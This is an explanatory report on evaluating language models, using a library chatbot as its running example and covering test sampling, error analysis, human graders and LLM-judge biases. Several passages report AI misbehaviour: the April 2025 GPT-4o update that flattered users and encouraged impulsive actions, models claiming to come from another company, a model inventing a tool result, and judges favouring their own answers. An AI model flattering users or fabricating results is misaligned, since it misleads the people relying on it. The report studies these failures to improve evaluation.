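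These two kinds of drift affect a test differently. If the library's developer notices a reply that quotes an abolished rule and adds "uses current rules" to the criteria, the test improves. If the developer relaxes "names the right branch" to "usually names the right branch" because the model often gets it wrong, the developer has lowered the pass mark to what the model can reach. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of how much of the drift is a real change in standards and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people saw, and raises this concern more about experts than lay users. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, since participants were adapting them to the outputs in front of them.

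Later work suggests that verdicts are unstable even without a clear trend. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. Individual ratings changed much more, and the team calculates that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently considered a real change of mind. Despite the paper's title, this is better evidence of noise than of drift. Research ideas are harder to judge than library replies, but a developer who rates replies by overall impression has the same problem to some degree.

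### A cheap repair

The developer can fix most of this in a few days, starting with the questions. The best source is messages that reached the library's inbox after the developer had collected the training examples. A random draw from these, with the spelling left alone, is a much better sample than questions the developer invents. People may write differently in a chat box than in an email, so real chats should replace the emails once the page is live. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes similar test sets, which keep real users' questions with minimal editing, because polished expert questions miss important failures, and add expert-written prompts for situations that users seldom bring up. The evaluators lock a core set before each run and don't change it in response to a model's performance.

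A random draw will contain few of the rare, high-stakes cases, such as a reader disputing a large fine. The developer can sort the inbox into groups, or strata, and sample each one separately. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) gives two reasons for doing so: it keeps the sample representative, and it removes the part of the chance error that comes from differences between groups. With the 80/20 split above, sampling each group in proportion to its size would cut the variance of the estimated failure rate by about a fifth, which is a modest gain. The stronger reason for the library is that high-stakes questions can have their own sample and pass mark. Any extra high-stakes questions sampled this way would distort the overall failure rate unless the developer leaves them out of it or weights them down to their real share.

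The library has to write down the pass rule before anyone reads the answers. Passing a system only if it has no failures in 59 questions would give strong evidence that its failure rate is below 5 per cent, but the rule is strict: a system with a true rate of 2 per cent would pass only 30 per cent of the time. Allowing up to four failures in 181 questions gives equally strong evidence, and the 2 per cent system would pass about 70 per cent of the time. The library might use the larger test for ordinary questions and require 59 answers with no failures for high-stakes ones.

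*AusClinBench* (2026) tests models against Australian clinical policy. Its developers raised the pass threshold from 90 to 95 per cent after seeing results, and they acknowledge that this made it easier to conclude that models fail. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, later answered 127 of 137 items correctly, or 92.7 per cent. The interval runs from 87.1 to 96.0 per cent, so the verdict is undecided under either threshold. The rule also set no maximum number of items, so checking the verdict each time new items arrive would make a wrong verdict more likely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, by contrast, fixed their pass marks before the reinforcement learning stage of their Greek project. When the models' compliance with an instruction to think in English improved by 9.1 points, they could report that the gain was real but fell short of the mark.

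Good criteria are hard to write in advance, and the original ten answers can help the developer draft them. One product builder interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues kept a list of what he liked and disliked in outputs and turned it into explicit criteria. A participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues wished the tool had made everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The developer can read a practice batch of about 20 answers, write the criteria, and leave those answers out of the count. If a criterion has to change later, the developer must regrade every answer.

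Someone other than the developer, perhaps a colleague from the enquiry desk, should grade the answers from a shuffled list without model names. Mixing in answers from the starting model keeps the grader from knowing which ones to favour. Repeating 20 early answers near the end shows how often the grader changes their verdict on identical text. At two minutes each, the 240 main answers take eight hours to grade.

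## What does informal testing find that benchmarks miss?

Grading the library's model on a random sample of readers' questions, using criteria written in advance, shows how often it fails in ways the developer anticipated. But someone has to notice a fault before anyone can write a criterion for it, and people often notice faults while testing a model informally.

An informal tester who gets an odd reply can ask more questions about it, whereas a benchmark's questions are fixed in advance. Following up this way is efficient because failures cluster. In the earlier example of routine and unusual questions, a random question exposes a fault 6.8 per cent of the time, but an unusual one does so 30 per cent of the time. A person also reads the whole reply, and so can notice problems that a program checking only the final line would miss, such as two pages of irrelevant history before the correct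 closing time.

### What users look for

In the vibe-testing survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 86 per cent of the 51 volunteers had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked what benchmarks miss, they most often chose how well a model fits their workflow and style. They mostly tested models on tasks from their own work and compared answers side by side. Correctness was still the most common criterion, chosen by 92 per cent, followed by clarity (59 per cent) and workflow fit (41 per cent).

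The volunteers came from social media, nearly all were technical, and 92 per cent used AI tools daily, so the percentages don't describe users in general. A mismatch between a user's impression and a benchmark score can also mean that the impression was wrong.

The researchers then collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Each one named a specific model, described at least one concrete prompt or task, and gave a qualitative judgement. The researchers used language models to extract the individual tests, then checked them by hand. From these they listed seven ways in which testers vary their prompts and eleven aspects of how testers judge the answers. Testers vary how much they leave unsaid, for example, and how tightly they constrain the answer. They judge how tiring an answer is to follow, whether the model resists instructions, and whether it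 gives consistent answers when asked again. The researchers picked the comparisons for variety, so the lists don't show how common each habit is, but they are still useful for planning a test. For example, none of the library developer's ten questions left anything unsaid, so a tester could add some that do.

### When the prompt fits the user

Itzhak and colleagues automated informal testing to see whether personal prompts and standards change which model people should prefer. They wrote profiles of four programmers, from a beginner to an advanced developer. A language model then rewrote 100 problems from MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python exercises, as each programmer might ask them. For comparison, the team also made neutral rewrites, which changed the wording but added nothing about the user.

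Two models then answered every version. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, that answer won. Otherwise, LLM judges (language models that grade other models' answers) chose the answer that the user in the profile would prefer. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model.

| User profile | Original prompt | Neutral rewrite | Personalised prompt |
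|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3 | 6 | 77 |
| Intermediate learner | 1 | 2 | 55 |
| AI researcher | 8 | 10 | 43 |
| Advanced developer | 91 | 93 | 58 |

For the beginner, GPT-5.1 went from losing almost every comparison to winning about three-quarters of them when the prompts included details about the user or the kind of answer wanted. Neutral rewording had almost no effect, so the added details caused the change. The researchers read some of the answers and found that GPT-5.1 tended to reply briefly, while GPT-OSS-20B explained things at length. A beginner would prefer the longer explanations, but the original prompt didn't identify the user as a beginner. GPT-5.1 adjusted its answers when the prompt included that information.

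Nearly all of this concerns how the models answered rather than whether they were correct. When the researchers counted every pair of correct answers as a tie, the beginner's comparison was a tie 94 per cent of the time on the original prompts and 86 per cent on the personalised ones, and GPT-5.1's win rate rose only from 2 to 10 per cent. A benchmark that scores only correctness would have shown little difference between the two models, although the LLM judges strongly preferred one or the other.

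The size of the effect is much less certain than it looks in the table. Six graduate students checked a sample of 32 comparisons, and on the original prompts they agreed with the LLM judges 89 per cent of the time. Only eight of the 32 used personalised prompts, and agreement on those was so low that the researchers call the result inconclusive. The sample also came from two other pairs of models, so no human checked the comparisons behind the 77 per cent figure.

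GPT-5.1 had also rewritten the prompts and served as one of the three judges. When Qwen3-32B rewrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 was no longer a judge, GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner rose from 4 to only 40 per cent, still a large shift but no longer a reversal. The researchers suspect that the change of judges explains the difference, but the choice of rewriter probably mattered too. If the three judges' votes counted equally, the change of judges can't be the whole explanation, because the other two judges must have given GPT-5.1 a win rate of about 65 per cent on its own rewrites even if it had voted for itself every time.

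It is also unclear how real beginners phrase their questions. Some would say they are new to Python, but many would just paste in the exercise, in which case the original prompt is the realistic one. The same problem arises at the library, where a reader who types "renew book" doesn't tell the model that she is 80 and has never used the website.

### Hand testing at Apertus

The experiment with programmers' profiles simulated informal testing, while the Apertus team did it on real models. Xu and colleagues report that hand testing repeatedly found behavior their benchmarks had missed. The models sometimes began repeating text when given prompts unlike their training data, and they followed instructions poorly over several turns of a conversation.

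Hand testing of version 1.5 also showed that the models sometimes claimed to come from another company, particularly in less widely used languages. Version 1.0 had not done this. The team checked the data from the later training stages and found nothing that would teach the models another provider's identity. They suspect the cause is text written by other models, either in the web pages used for the initial training or in published reasoning examples. An English-speaking tester could easily miss this fault, and few people would think to add "Who made you?" in thirty languages to a benchmark before they had seen the problem.

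Degeneration shows how an informal complaint can become a measurement. Users of version 1.0 reported that long conversations broke down, especially when they switched languages, and no benchmark had measured this. The team responded with an automated metric based on repeated n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. A common form of such a ratio is

$$R_n = 1-\frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

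A reply that never repeats a run of four words has $R_4 = 0$. If the library's model writes "the library opens at nine" ten times in a row, the 50 words contain 47 four-word runs, of which only five are distinct, so $R_4$ is 0.89. A program can compute $R_4$ for thousands of replies and flag those above a threshold. Choosing the threshold takes care, because a correct list of opening hours for six branches also repeats phrases.

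The team used the metric to see which training stages helped. In the 70-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning only reduced the rate of degenerate output from 11.2 to 10.6 per cent, and most of the improvement came from the preference training that followed. Xu and colleagues also mention a simple classifier that uses the 8-billion-parameter model's internal values to detect a collapse before it appears in the text.

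The team computes the metric on answers to a small set of benchmarks, but users had complained about long conversations in more than one language. A model could score well on the metric and still fail in those conversations. When the library's developer turns a complaint into a test, the test should reproduce the conditions of the complaint as closely as possible, including the earlier messages.

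A month before the release, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 outside organisations tried the models and found further faults. One company, OnPrem.ai, traced a failure in which the larger model called a tool, such as a search, then kept writing and generated a false result for it. The cause was a faulty text-generation setting, and the company confirmed that the corrected setting worked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

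The best-known case of a company trusting good numbers over its testers' doubts is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began withdrawing the update the next day.

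OpenAI published two accounts within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term user feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the decision to release the update. The update had gone through automated evaluations, safety tests, a trial with a small number of users and hands-on testing by experienced staff, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". The automated evaluations generally looked good and the users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

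The testers had noticed a change in tone and style, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of the tests used to approve a release measured it. The metrics therefore didn't contradict the testers about sycophancy. This supports a narrower lesson than the common reading of the episode as a victory of intuition over metrics. OpenAI concluded that it should give spot checks more weight, and one of its remedies was to add a test for sycophancy.

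The numbers that looked good also came partly from intuition. Trials of this kind record users' quick reactions, such as thumbs up or down, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use, and flattery easily wins quick approval. The update had also added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A trial based on similar reactions was therefore unlikely to expose the problem. The experts, by contrast, spent a long time with the model and knew the company's published standards for its behavior.

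The missing evidence is how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80 per cent of the bad ones. If they also feel uneasy about 40 per cent of the good ones, their unease raises the chance that an update is bad from 10 to 18 per cent. If they feel uneasy about only 10 per cent of the good ones, it raises the chance to 47 per cent. OpenAI's accounts don't give either rate, and one failure isn't enough to estimate them. Still, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, even an 18 per cent chance of a bad update would have justified spending a few days finding out what the testers had noticed.

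### Error analysis

An impression that a model's outputs are "slightly off" is hard to act on, but error analysis can turn it into specific faults that a developer can count and fix. The developer reads a sample of outputs, describes each fault in plain words, groups similar faults, counts the faults in each group, and writes tests for the frequent and serious ones.

Researchers have borrowed much of the method from the social sciences, where sorting material without fixed categories is called open coding. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) describes a version called open card sorting, used on models that had to work out what a piece of code does. Each failed line of reasoning became a card, annotators grouped similar cards, and the researchers agreed on the final categories. In one failure, the model misunderstood a Python function that splits text. *An Empirical Study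 on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) used more stages to categorize the failures of AI agents that repair reported software faults. Two annotators proposed categories from a pilot sample, and these were refined during the full annotation. An agent's run could receive more than one label, which suits long runs where several things go wrong.

Suppose the library's developer and a colleague from the enquiry desk read 100 answers to real questions and find these faults:

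| Fault | Answers | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Gives opening hours without naming the branch | 9 | Ask about hours without naming a branch; the reply must name one or ask which |
| Buries the answer under background | 7 | The answer must appear in the first two sentences |
| Quotes an abolished late fee | 3 | Search replies to fee questions for the old amounts |
| Ignores the second of two questions | 2 | Ask two things at once; the reply must answer both |

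The developer should probably fix the error about the abolished fee first, although it is only the third most common, because a reader might pay money they don't owe. If the developer has saved the search results with each answer, they can easily see whether the old fee came from an outdated page or from the staff replies used in training. An outdated page needs replacing, while an error learned from the staff replies may require new examples and another training run.

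A sample of 100 answers is enough to find common faults but not to rank them precisely. The 95 per cent interval is about 4 to 16 per cent for the missing branch name and about 3 to 14 per cent for buried answers, so either fault could be more common. A fault that affects 1 per cent of answers has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample.

Larger projects let a language model do some of the labelling. *CangjieBench* (2026) tests whether models can write programs in Cangjie, a programming language with little public code to learn from. Its seven error categories came from open coding of 788 failed GPT-5 programs, and another model then assigned a category to every failure. The researchers started with GPT-5 because weaker models failed almost all the time by using the syntax of other languages, which would have hidden other kinds of fault. They also started with tasks that gave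 only a written description, with no Python version to copy from, so that each error reflected a gap in the model's knowledge of Cangjie.

The counts helped to explain why some remedies did little. When the prompt included retrieved Cangjie code or documentation, foreign syntax still accounted for 56 to 61 per cent of the failures. With a method that constrained the syntax, it accounted for about 28 to 30 per cent. These are shares of the remaining failures, and a share can fall simply because other faults have become more common, so a developer comparing two versions of a model should also look at the raw counts.

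*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) automates the reading too. A model writes a sentence or two about what went wrong in each answer, then summarises these descriptions for the whole dataset. At the library's scale this would save perhaps a day, and the developer would lose the chance to notice something odd that the model missed. The method makes more sense with thousands of failures, if somebody still reads a sample of them.

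Tests based on error analysis need new questions, as any retest does after a repair, and they should be kept out of the random sample used to measure the overall failure rate.

### Testing by capability

Error analysis starts from faults that have already appeared. A developer can also work from a list of things the model ought to be able to do. CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, arranges tests in a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, typos, names or the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

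- A minimum functionality test asks many simple questions with known answers. For the library, the template "Is the [branch] library open on [day]?" gives 42 questions for six branches and seven days.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping two letters in a word. The closing time in the reply should stay the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. If the library charges children lower fees, adding that the borrower is nine should lower the fee in the reply.

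The method dates from before chatbots were common, and the researchers tried it mainly on models that classify text or pick out answers. One was a commercial Microsoft service that classified texts as positive or negative. Its team already used public benchmarks and their own test sets, including one for negation, and had fixed many faults reported by customers. In a session of about five hours, they thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 with the researchers' help, and found many faults they hadn't known about.

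The session had no comparison group, so five hours of any concentrated testing might have done as well. In a second study, which did compare groups, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided and found an average of 2.2 faults that they rated as worth fixing. Six who also received a list of capabilities found 5.5, and six who had the list plus tools for generating test cases from templates found 6.2. The groups were small, but most of the gain apparently came from the list, which takes almost no effort to make. Unaided testers covered only about three capabilities on average, compared with seven or eight in the other groups.

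The method also showed that a good benchmark score can hide a specific weakness. A version of BERT, an early language model, was 91.5 per cent accurate on the benchmark's sentences that contained negation, but it failed 85 per cent of the time on simple sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

Invariance tests are harder to apply to generated replies than to labels. A classifier passes if its prediction stays the same, but a chatbot may word its answer differently every time and still be right. The library's test would have to extract the closing time from each reply and compare only that.

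Later work has addressed different parts of the problem. The study of very rare failures described earlier used templates on a far larger scale. Itzhak and colleagues discuss two tools for measuring qualities that vibe-testers care about. VibeCheck (2024) measures differences in style between models, but across a population of users rather than for one person. Vibe Checker (2025) gives coding tasks extra instructions that a program can verify, and leaves out softer qualities such as tone. Someone still has to decide what a good answer looks like for those qualities and who should grade it.

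## How is the quality of the outputs measured?

Before choosing how to measure quality, the library has to split "a good answer" into criteria that someone can check one at a time. For example, a program can search a reply for the library's old late fee, but it can't easily tell whether the reply is courteous. A colleague from the enquiry desk can judge both in about two minutes per answer.

### Five criteria for a library answer

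| Criterion | An answer passes if | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Every time, fee and name matches the current rules | It gives the abolished late fee |
| Complete | The reader can act on it without writing again | It ignores the second of two questions |
| Supported | The rules found by the search contain every claim it makes | It gives a closing time that the model guessed |
| Right tone | It is plain and courteous, and the answer comes early | It opens with two paragraphs of history |
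| Declines when it should | It refers questions that the rules don't settle to the desk, and answers the rest | It promises to waive a fine |

An answer can be correct but unsupported, as when the search finds nothing and the model guesses the right closing time. Its next guess may be wrong. An answer can also be supported but incorrect, because the search found an outdated page and the model repeated it accurately. Measuring how well the system declines requires two counts, one of the questions it answered but should have declined and one of the questions it declined but should have answered. The second count is needed because a system that refers everybody to the desk makes no errors of the first kind but is useless.

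Each criterion can be graded pass or fail. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) recommends this over rating scales because it encourages clear criteria and makes it easier to get automated graders to agree with people. The developer should keep the five results separate as well as combining them. If 4 per cent of answers fail each criterion, the share that fails at least one could be anywhere from 4 per cent (if the same answers fail all five) to 20 per cent (if no answer fails more than one).

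Separate scores don't always provide separate information, though. To prepare the preference training for Apertus, Xu and colleagues had a language model rate more than 6 million answers on four aspects, including honesty and instruction following, with a separate request for each aspect. The four scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92, so together they provided little more information than a single overall rating. Good answers may in fact be good on all four aspects, or a general impression of each answer may have affected all its scores. Narrow questions such as "Does the reply name the branch?" make the second explanation less likely.

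### A held-out set without copies

The random sample of the library's newer messages, described earlier, can serve as the held-out set. Someone at the desk should use the current rules to list the facts that a good answer to each question needs, since an archived staff reply may quote an old fee.

New messages can still overlap with the training data. Staff paste stock replies, so a question that arrived yesterday may have a reply that appears word for word among the 4,000 training examples. A common way to look for near-duplicates is to compare the sets of $n$-word runs, $A$ and $B$, in two texts:

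$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

When questions are compared by their three-word runs, "What time does the Eastgate branch close on Saturday?" scores 6/8, or 0.75, against the same question about Friday, although the answers may differ. It scores 0 against "How late is Eastgate open on Saturdays?", which asks for the same fact. A developer should therefore compare the replies too, and read the matches before acting on them, because many of the matches that Xu and colleagues found in their own training data were false.

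Deleting every near-duplicate from the library's test would also be a mistake, because readers ask about Saturday hours every week. It is better to mark these questions and report separate pass rates for questions with and without a close match in the training data. The combined rate estimates what readers will experience, and the rate on unmatched questions gives a better idea of how the system handles new ones.

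### What a program can check

A program can check some criteria by looking for a specific fact in the output, such as a closing time. If the output is code, the program can run it and see whether it passes the tests. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time, but they work only if the program can find the answer in the output.

In the Apertus report, one model's score on AI2D, a set of multiple-choice questions about diagrams, depended heavily on which reply formats the scoring software accepted. The software gave credit only for a bare option letter. EuroVLM, one of the models that Xu and colleagues compared with their own, replied in prose 74.6 per cent of the time and scored 15.8 per cent. When they rescored the same replies with a program that accepted prose, EuroVLM got 64.3 per cent. The two scores are consistent, because about a quarter of the replies were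 bare letters and a score of 15.8 per cent means that about 62 per cent of those were right. EuroVLM still came last of the models tested, but by 6 points instead of 54. The lower score is a fair measure of how often users who want a bare letter would get a usable reply, but a poor measure of how well the model reads diagrams.

Answer style can also change how often a model is right. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned one set of models on text alone and another on text, images and audio, with no worked reasoning in either set's training data. The second set scored 35.5 points lower on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. The prompt asked for step-by-step working, but the second set mostly replied with only the final number (a median of 4 words, against 137 for the text-only models). A more tolerant scoring program probably wouldn't have helped, because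 a model that skips the working makes more mistakes. The team left MGSM out of its average. With MGSM included, the average change would have been a loss of 2 points instead of about zero, and readers might have concluded that training on images had made the models worse at handling text.

Xu and colleagues list other ways in which benchmark software can distort scores:

- Default settings often suit models without chat training. They put worked examples in the prompt, set the temperature to 0 and allow only short outputs, which makes chat models look worse than they are. Models that reason at length suffer most, because the limit cuts them off before they reach an answer.
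- Scores on tool use depend on whether the scoring program expects the format in which the model writes its calls.
- Differences in prompt formatting, or errors in converting a saved model for the serving software, can shift scores without any warning.
- On small benchmarks, differences mean little without repeated runs.

The software isn't always the cause of a cut-off answer. In the same fine-tuning experiments, about a quarter of the reasoning traces became repetitive and never finished, even with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Raising the limit lets a long answer finish but doesn't help with one that would never end, so a developer should count unfinished answers separately before deciding what they mean.

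Before adopting a benchmark, the Apertus team checks that its software can reproduce the published scores of other open models. The library has no published scores to reproduce, so its developer can test the scoring program on 20 good answers worded in different ways and 20 bad ones, and see which ones it scores incorrectly.

### Overlap with a reference answer

Where no single fact settles the matter, a program can measure how closely the reply resembles a reference answer. One such measure, ChrF, compares short runs of characters. It combines precision $P$ (the share of the reply's runs that also occur in the reference) with recall $R$ (the share of the reference's runs that occur in the reply):

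$$\text{ChrF}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R},$$

where $\beta$, usually 2, gives recall more weight.

For the library, word overlap can score a wrong answer above a correct one. If the reference is "The Eastgate branch closes at 5 pm on Saturday", the same sentence with "8 pm" matches eight of the nine words, while the correct answer "Five o'clock" matches none.

It works better for translation, where a good answer has to stay close to a particular text, but even there the scale is slippery. Xu and colleagues measured translations with ChrF and also had bilingual people rate translations from 0 to 100 without knowing which model had written them. For German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, the rough order was the same:

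| Model | ChrF | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 62.2 | 77.1 |
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 51.4 | 51.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 32.7 | 0.0 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 31.4 | 3.5 |

People considered translations with a ChrF of 33 worthless. For English into Croatian, Ministral had a ChrF of 52.1 and a human rating of 93.8, while translations into Sursilvan with almost the same ChrF had a human rating of 52. Overlap scores such as ChrF can help rank systems on one task, but they don't show whether any of the systems is good enough to use.

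### Human graders and their agreement

Tone and completeness need to be graded by a reader using a rubric that defines each criterion and gives examples of passing and failing answers. At least two people should grade some of the same answers independently, because disagreement often exposes a vague rule. For example, one grader may consider a reply complete if it links to the renewal page, while another wants the steps in the reply itself.

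The percentage of answers on which two graders agree is misleading when most answers are good. Two people who passed 90 per cent of answers at random would agree 82 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two graders agree on 90 of 100 answers. If each passed 90, the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.82 and kappa is 0.44. If each passed 50, $p_e$ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. Because kappa depends so much on the share of good answers, it is best reported beside the raw percentage of agreement, as Itzhak and colleagues do for their judges.

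A version called Fleiss' kappa handles more than two graders. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, asked three experts to group 1,000 answers by quality and measured a kappa of 0.64. That is respectable, because the researchers deliberately picked answers that were hard to tell apart. High agreement doesn't show that the graders are right, since two colleagues who both remember the old late fee will agree and both be wrong.

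### How LLM judges go wrong

An LLM judge can apply the same rubric to thousands of answers. Its prompt needs to include the current rules, because otherwise it checks the answers against what it learned in training. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) also suggests allowing the verdict "Unknown", so that the judge doesn't have to guess when it lacks evidence.

The same paper states that judges "overwhelmingly prefer the first option" when they compare two answers. This was a serious problem in 2024, but it has mostly disappeared in newer judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave seven LLM judges pairs of answers and then changed one thing that shouldn't affect the verdict. They also sent each original prompt twice to measure how often the verdict changed anyway, and subtracted that rate from their results. After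 this correction, swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 per cent of the verdicts for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 per cent for five judges from 2026. Asking in both orders and accepting a winner only when the two verdicts agree deals with the remaining bias.

Length bias has partly reversed. One of the 2024 judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured padded answers, whereas all five from 2026 marked padding down despite instructions to ignore length. The researchers count this as a bias, but the library might welcome it, since burying the answer under background was its second most common fault. This change may not apply to all judges. According to *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges of answers about images were more sensitive to length than to order, and some strongly favoured the wordier answer.

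Tone and citations still affect the 2026 judges' verdicts. On questions with definite answers, the judges picked the better reply 94 to 98 per cent of the time. This fell to between 77 and 84 per cent after the researchers added padding or rewrote one reply in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Some of the rewrites may have made the reply less clear, which would justify a different verdict. The judges were also less likely to pick the better answer when it included a made-up citation. It may be reasonable to penalise a fake source, but a good library answer links to the rule it relies on, so the developer should check whether real links have the same effect.

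Adding more judges may not help much, because a majority vote can't correct mistakes that most of the judges share. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict and write no explanation. These were more biased than the 2026 LLM judges, but the same prompts tended to cause errors in both kinds, with a correlation of 0.95. The decision models' main advantage is that they cost about a thirty-seventh as much, but even the LLM judges cost only between 31 cents and about 7 dollars per thousand verdicts, which a library can afford.

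Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model that picks its own answer may be right. Yang and colleagues had 20 models, most of them from 2025, answer the same 100 questions. Two other models scored the answers on a ten-point scale, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equally good. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answer with an equally good one twice, with the order swapped. The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it chose an arbitrary answer both times when neither was its own.

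Of the 20 models tested as judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74 per cent of the time against a baseline of 43 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19 per cent of the time against a baseline of 42 per cent. The common warning that judges prefer their own work is therefore wrong about half the time, but a bias against their own work makes a test just as unfair. The study's main weakness is that two other language models decided which answers were equally good. When people sorted deliberately difficult pairs into equal and unequal, they agreed with those two models 80 per cent of the time.

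The bias fell by 31.5 per cent on average when the judges compared the answers on five criteria, one at a time, and took a majority vote. The baseline judge scored each answer separately, so some of the reduction may come from comparing answers side by side. The simplest precaution for the library is to choose a judge from a different family than the fine-tuned model.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

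These studies don't show how well a judge will grade library replies. Most of the tests also used pairs of answers, while the library wants a verdict on each answer alone. The developer has to compare the judge's verdicts with human grades to measure its sensitivity, $Se$, which is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, $Sp$, which is the share of bad answers it fails.

If $\pi$ is the true pass rate, the judge passes most of the good answers and some of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate is

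$$q=\pi\,Se+(1-\pi)(1-Sp).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the correction:

$$\pi=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

Suppose the judge passes 80 per cent of the library's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The true pass rate is then 0.40/0.55, or about 73 per cent. Out of 1,000 answers, 727 are good and the judge passes 691 of them. It also passes 109 of the 273 bad ones, which brings the total to 800.

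This judge passes two of every five bad answers, yet it would look quite good by the usual measures. It agrees with the human graders on 85 per cent of answers, with a kappa of 0.60.

**The judge's rates have to be measured on the same kind of answers it will grade.** A judge that catches nearly every irrelevant reply may miss most wrong fees. If the developer tested it on crude, made-up mistakes and found a specificity of 0.90, the formula would give a pass rate of 82 per cent instead of 73. Fine-tuning can cause the same problem, because a model that has learned the staff's style makes mistakes that sound like the staff. Rates measured on the starting model's answers may therefore overstate the judge's accuracy on the fine-tuned model's answers.

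Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's errors cancel when it grades a model before and after a change, provided its error rates stay the same. The formula supports this only in part, because the observed difference is then the true difference multiplied by $Se+Sp-1$. The library's judge would show a real gain of 10 points as 5.5 points, which is in the right direction but harder to distinguish from noise.

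**The rates are estimates too.** If human graders have found $m_g$ good and $m_b$ bad answers in a random sample, and the judge has graded $n$ further answers, the standard error of the corrected pass rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{Se+Sp-1}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\pi^2\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_g}+(1-\pi)^2\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_b}}.$$

With 1,000 judged answers and 200 human-graded ones, of which 145 are good and 55 bad, the standard error is 4.7 points and the 95 per cent interval runs from 64 to 82 per cent. Someone who relied on the judge's verdicts alone would report 80 per cent, plus or minus 2.5 points.

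The 200 human grades alone would give an estimate of 73 per cent, plus or minus 6 points, which is a narrower interval than the judge's. Even with unlimited judged answers, the judge's interval would only shrink to about 8 points either way, because the uncertainty about its two error rates would remain. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition under which a judge does better than the human grades alone, and this judge doesn't meet it. With a specificity of 0.90, the judge would meet the condition and narrow the interval to about 5 points.

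A method called prediction-powered inference uses the human grades more efficiently. It takes the judge's average on the large set and adds the average difference between the human and judge grades on the small one. For the library's original judge, this gives an interval of slightly under 6 points either way, so the judge saves almost no work. The developer would do better to improve the judge's prompt or grade more answers by hand.

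### Certifying a failure rate

Feng and colleagues designed their method for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a system fails on fewer than 10 per cent of questions. They calculate the share of answers the judge would flag if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit, then lower that figure to allow for chance and for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The library's judge flags 60 per cent of bad answers and 5 per cent of good ones, so it would flag 10.5 per cent of answers at a true failure rate of 10 per cent. With 1,000 judged answers and 200 human-graded ones, 20 of them bad, the system is certified only if the judge flags fewer than about 7.1 per cent. The judge would flag 5 per cent of even a perfect system's answers, so the margin is narrow.

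In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, the method wrongly certified systems at close to the intended rate of 5 per cent. Prediction-powered methods usually certified more of the systems that should have passed, and both approaches did worse than an ideal test that used the judge's exact error rates. The method relies on approximations that become unreliable when the human sample contains very few failures, which limits its use on good systems because they rarely fail.

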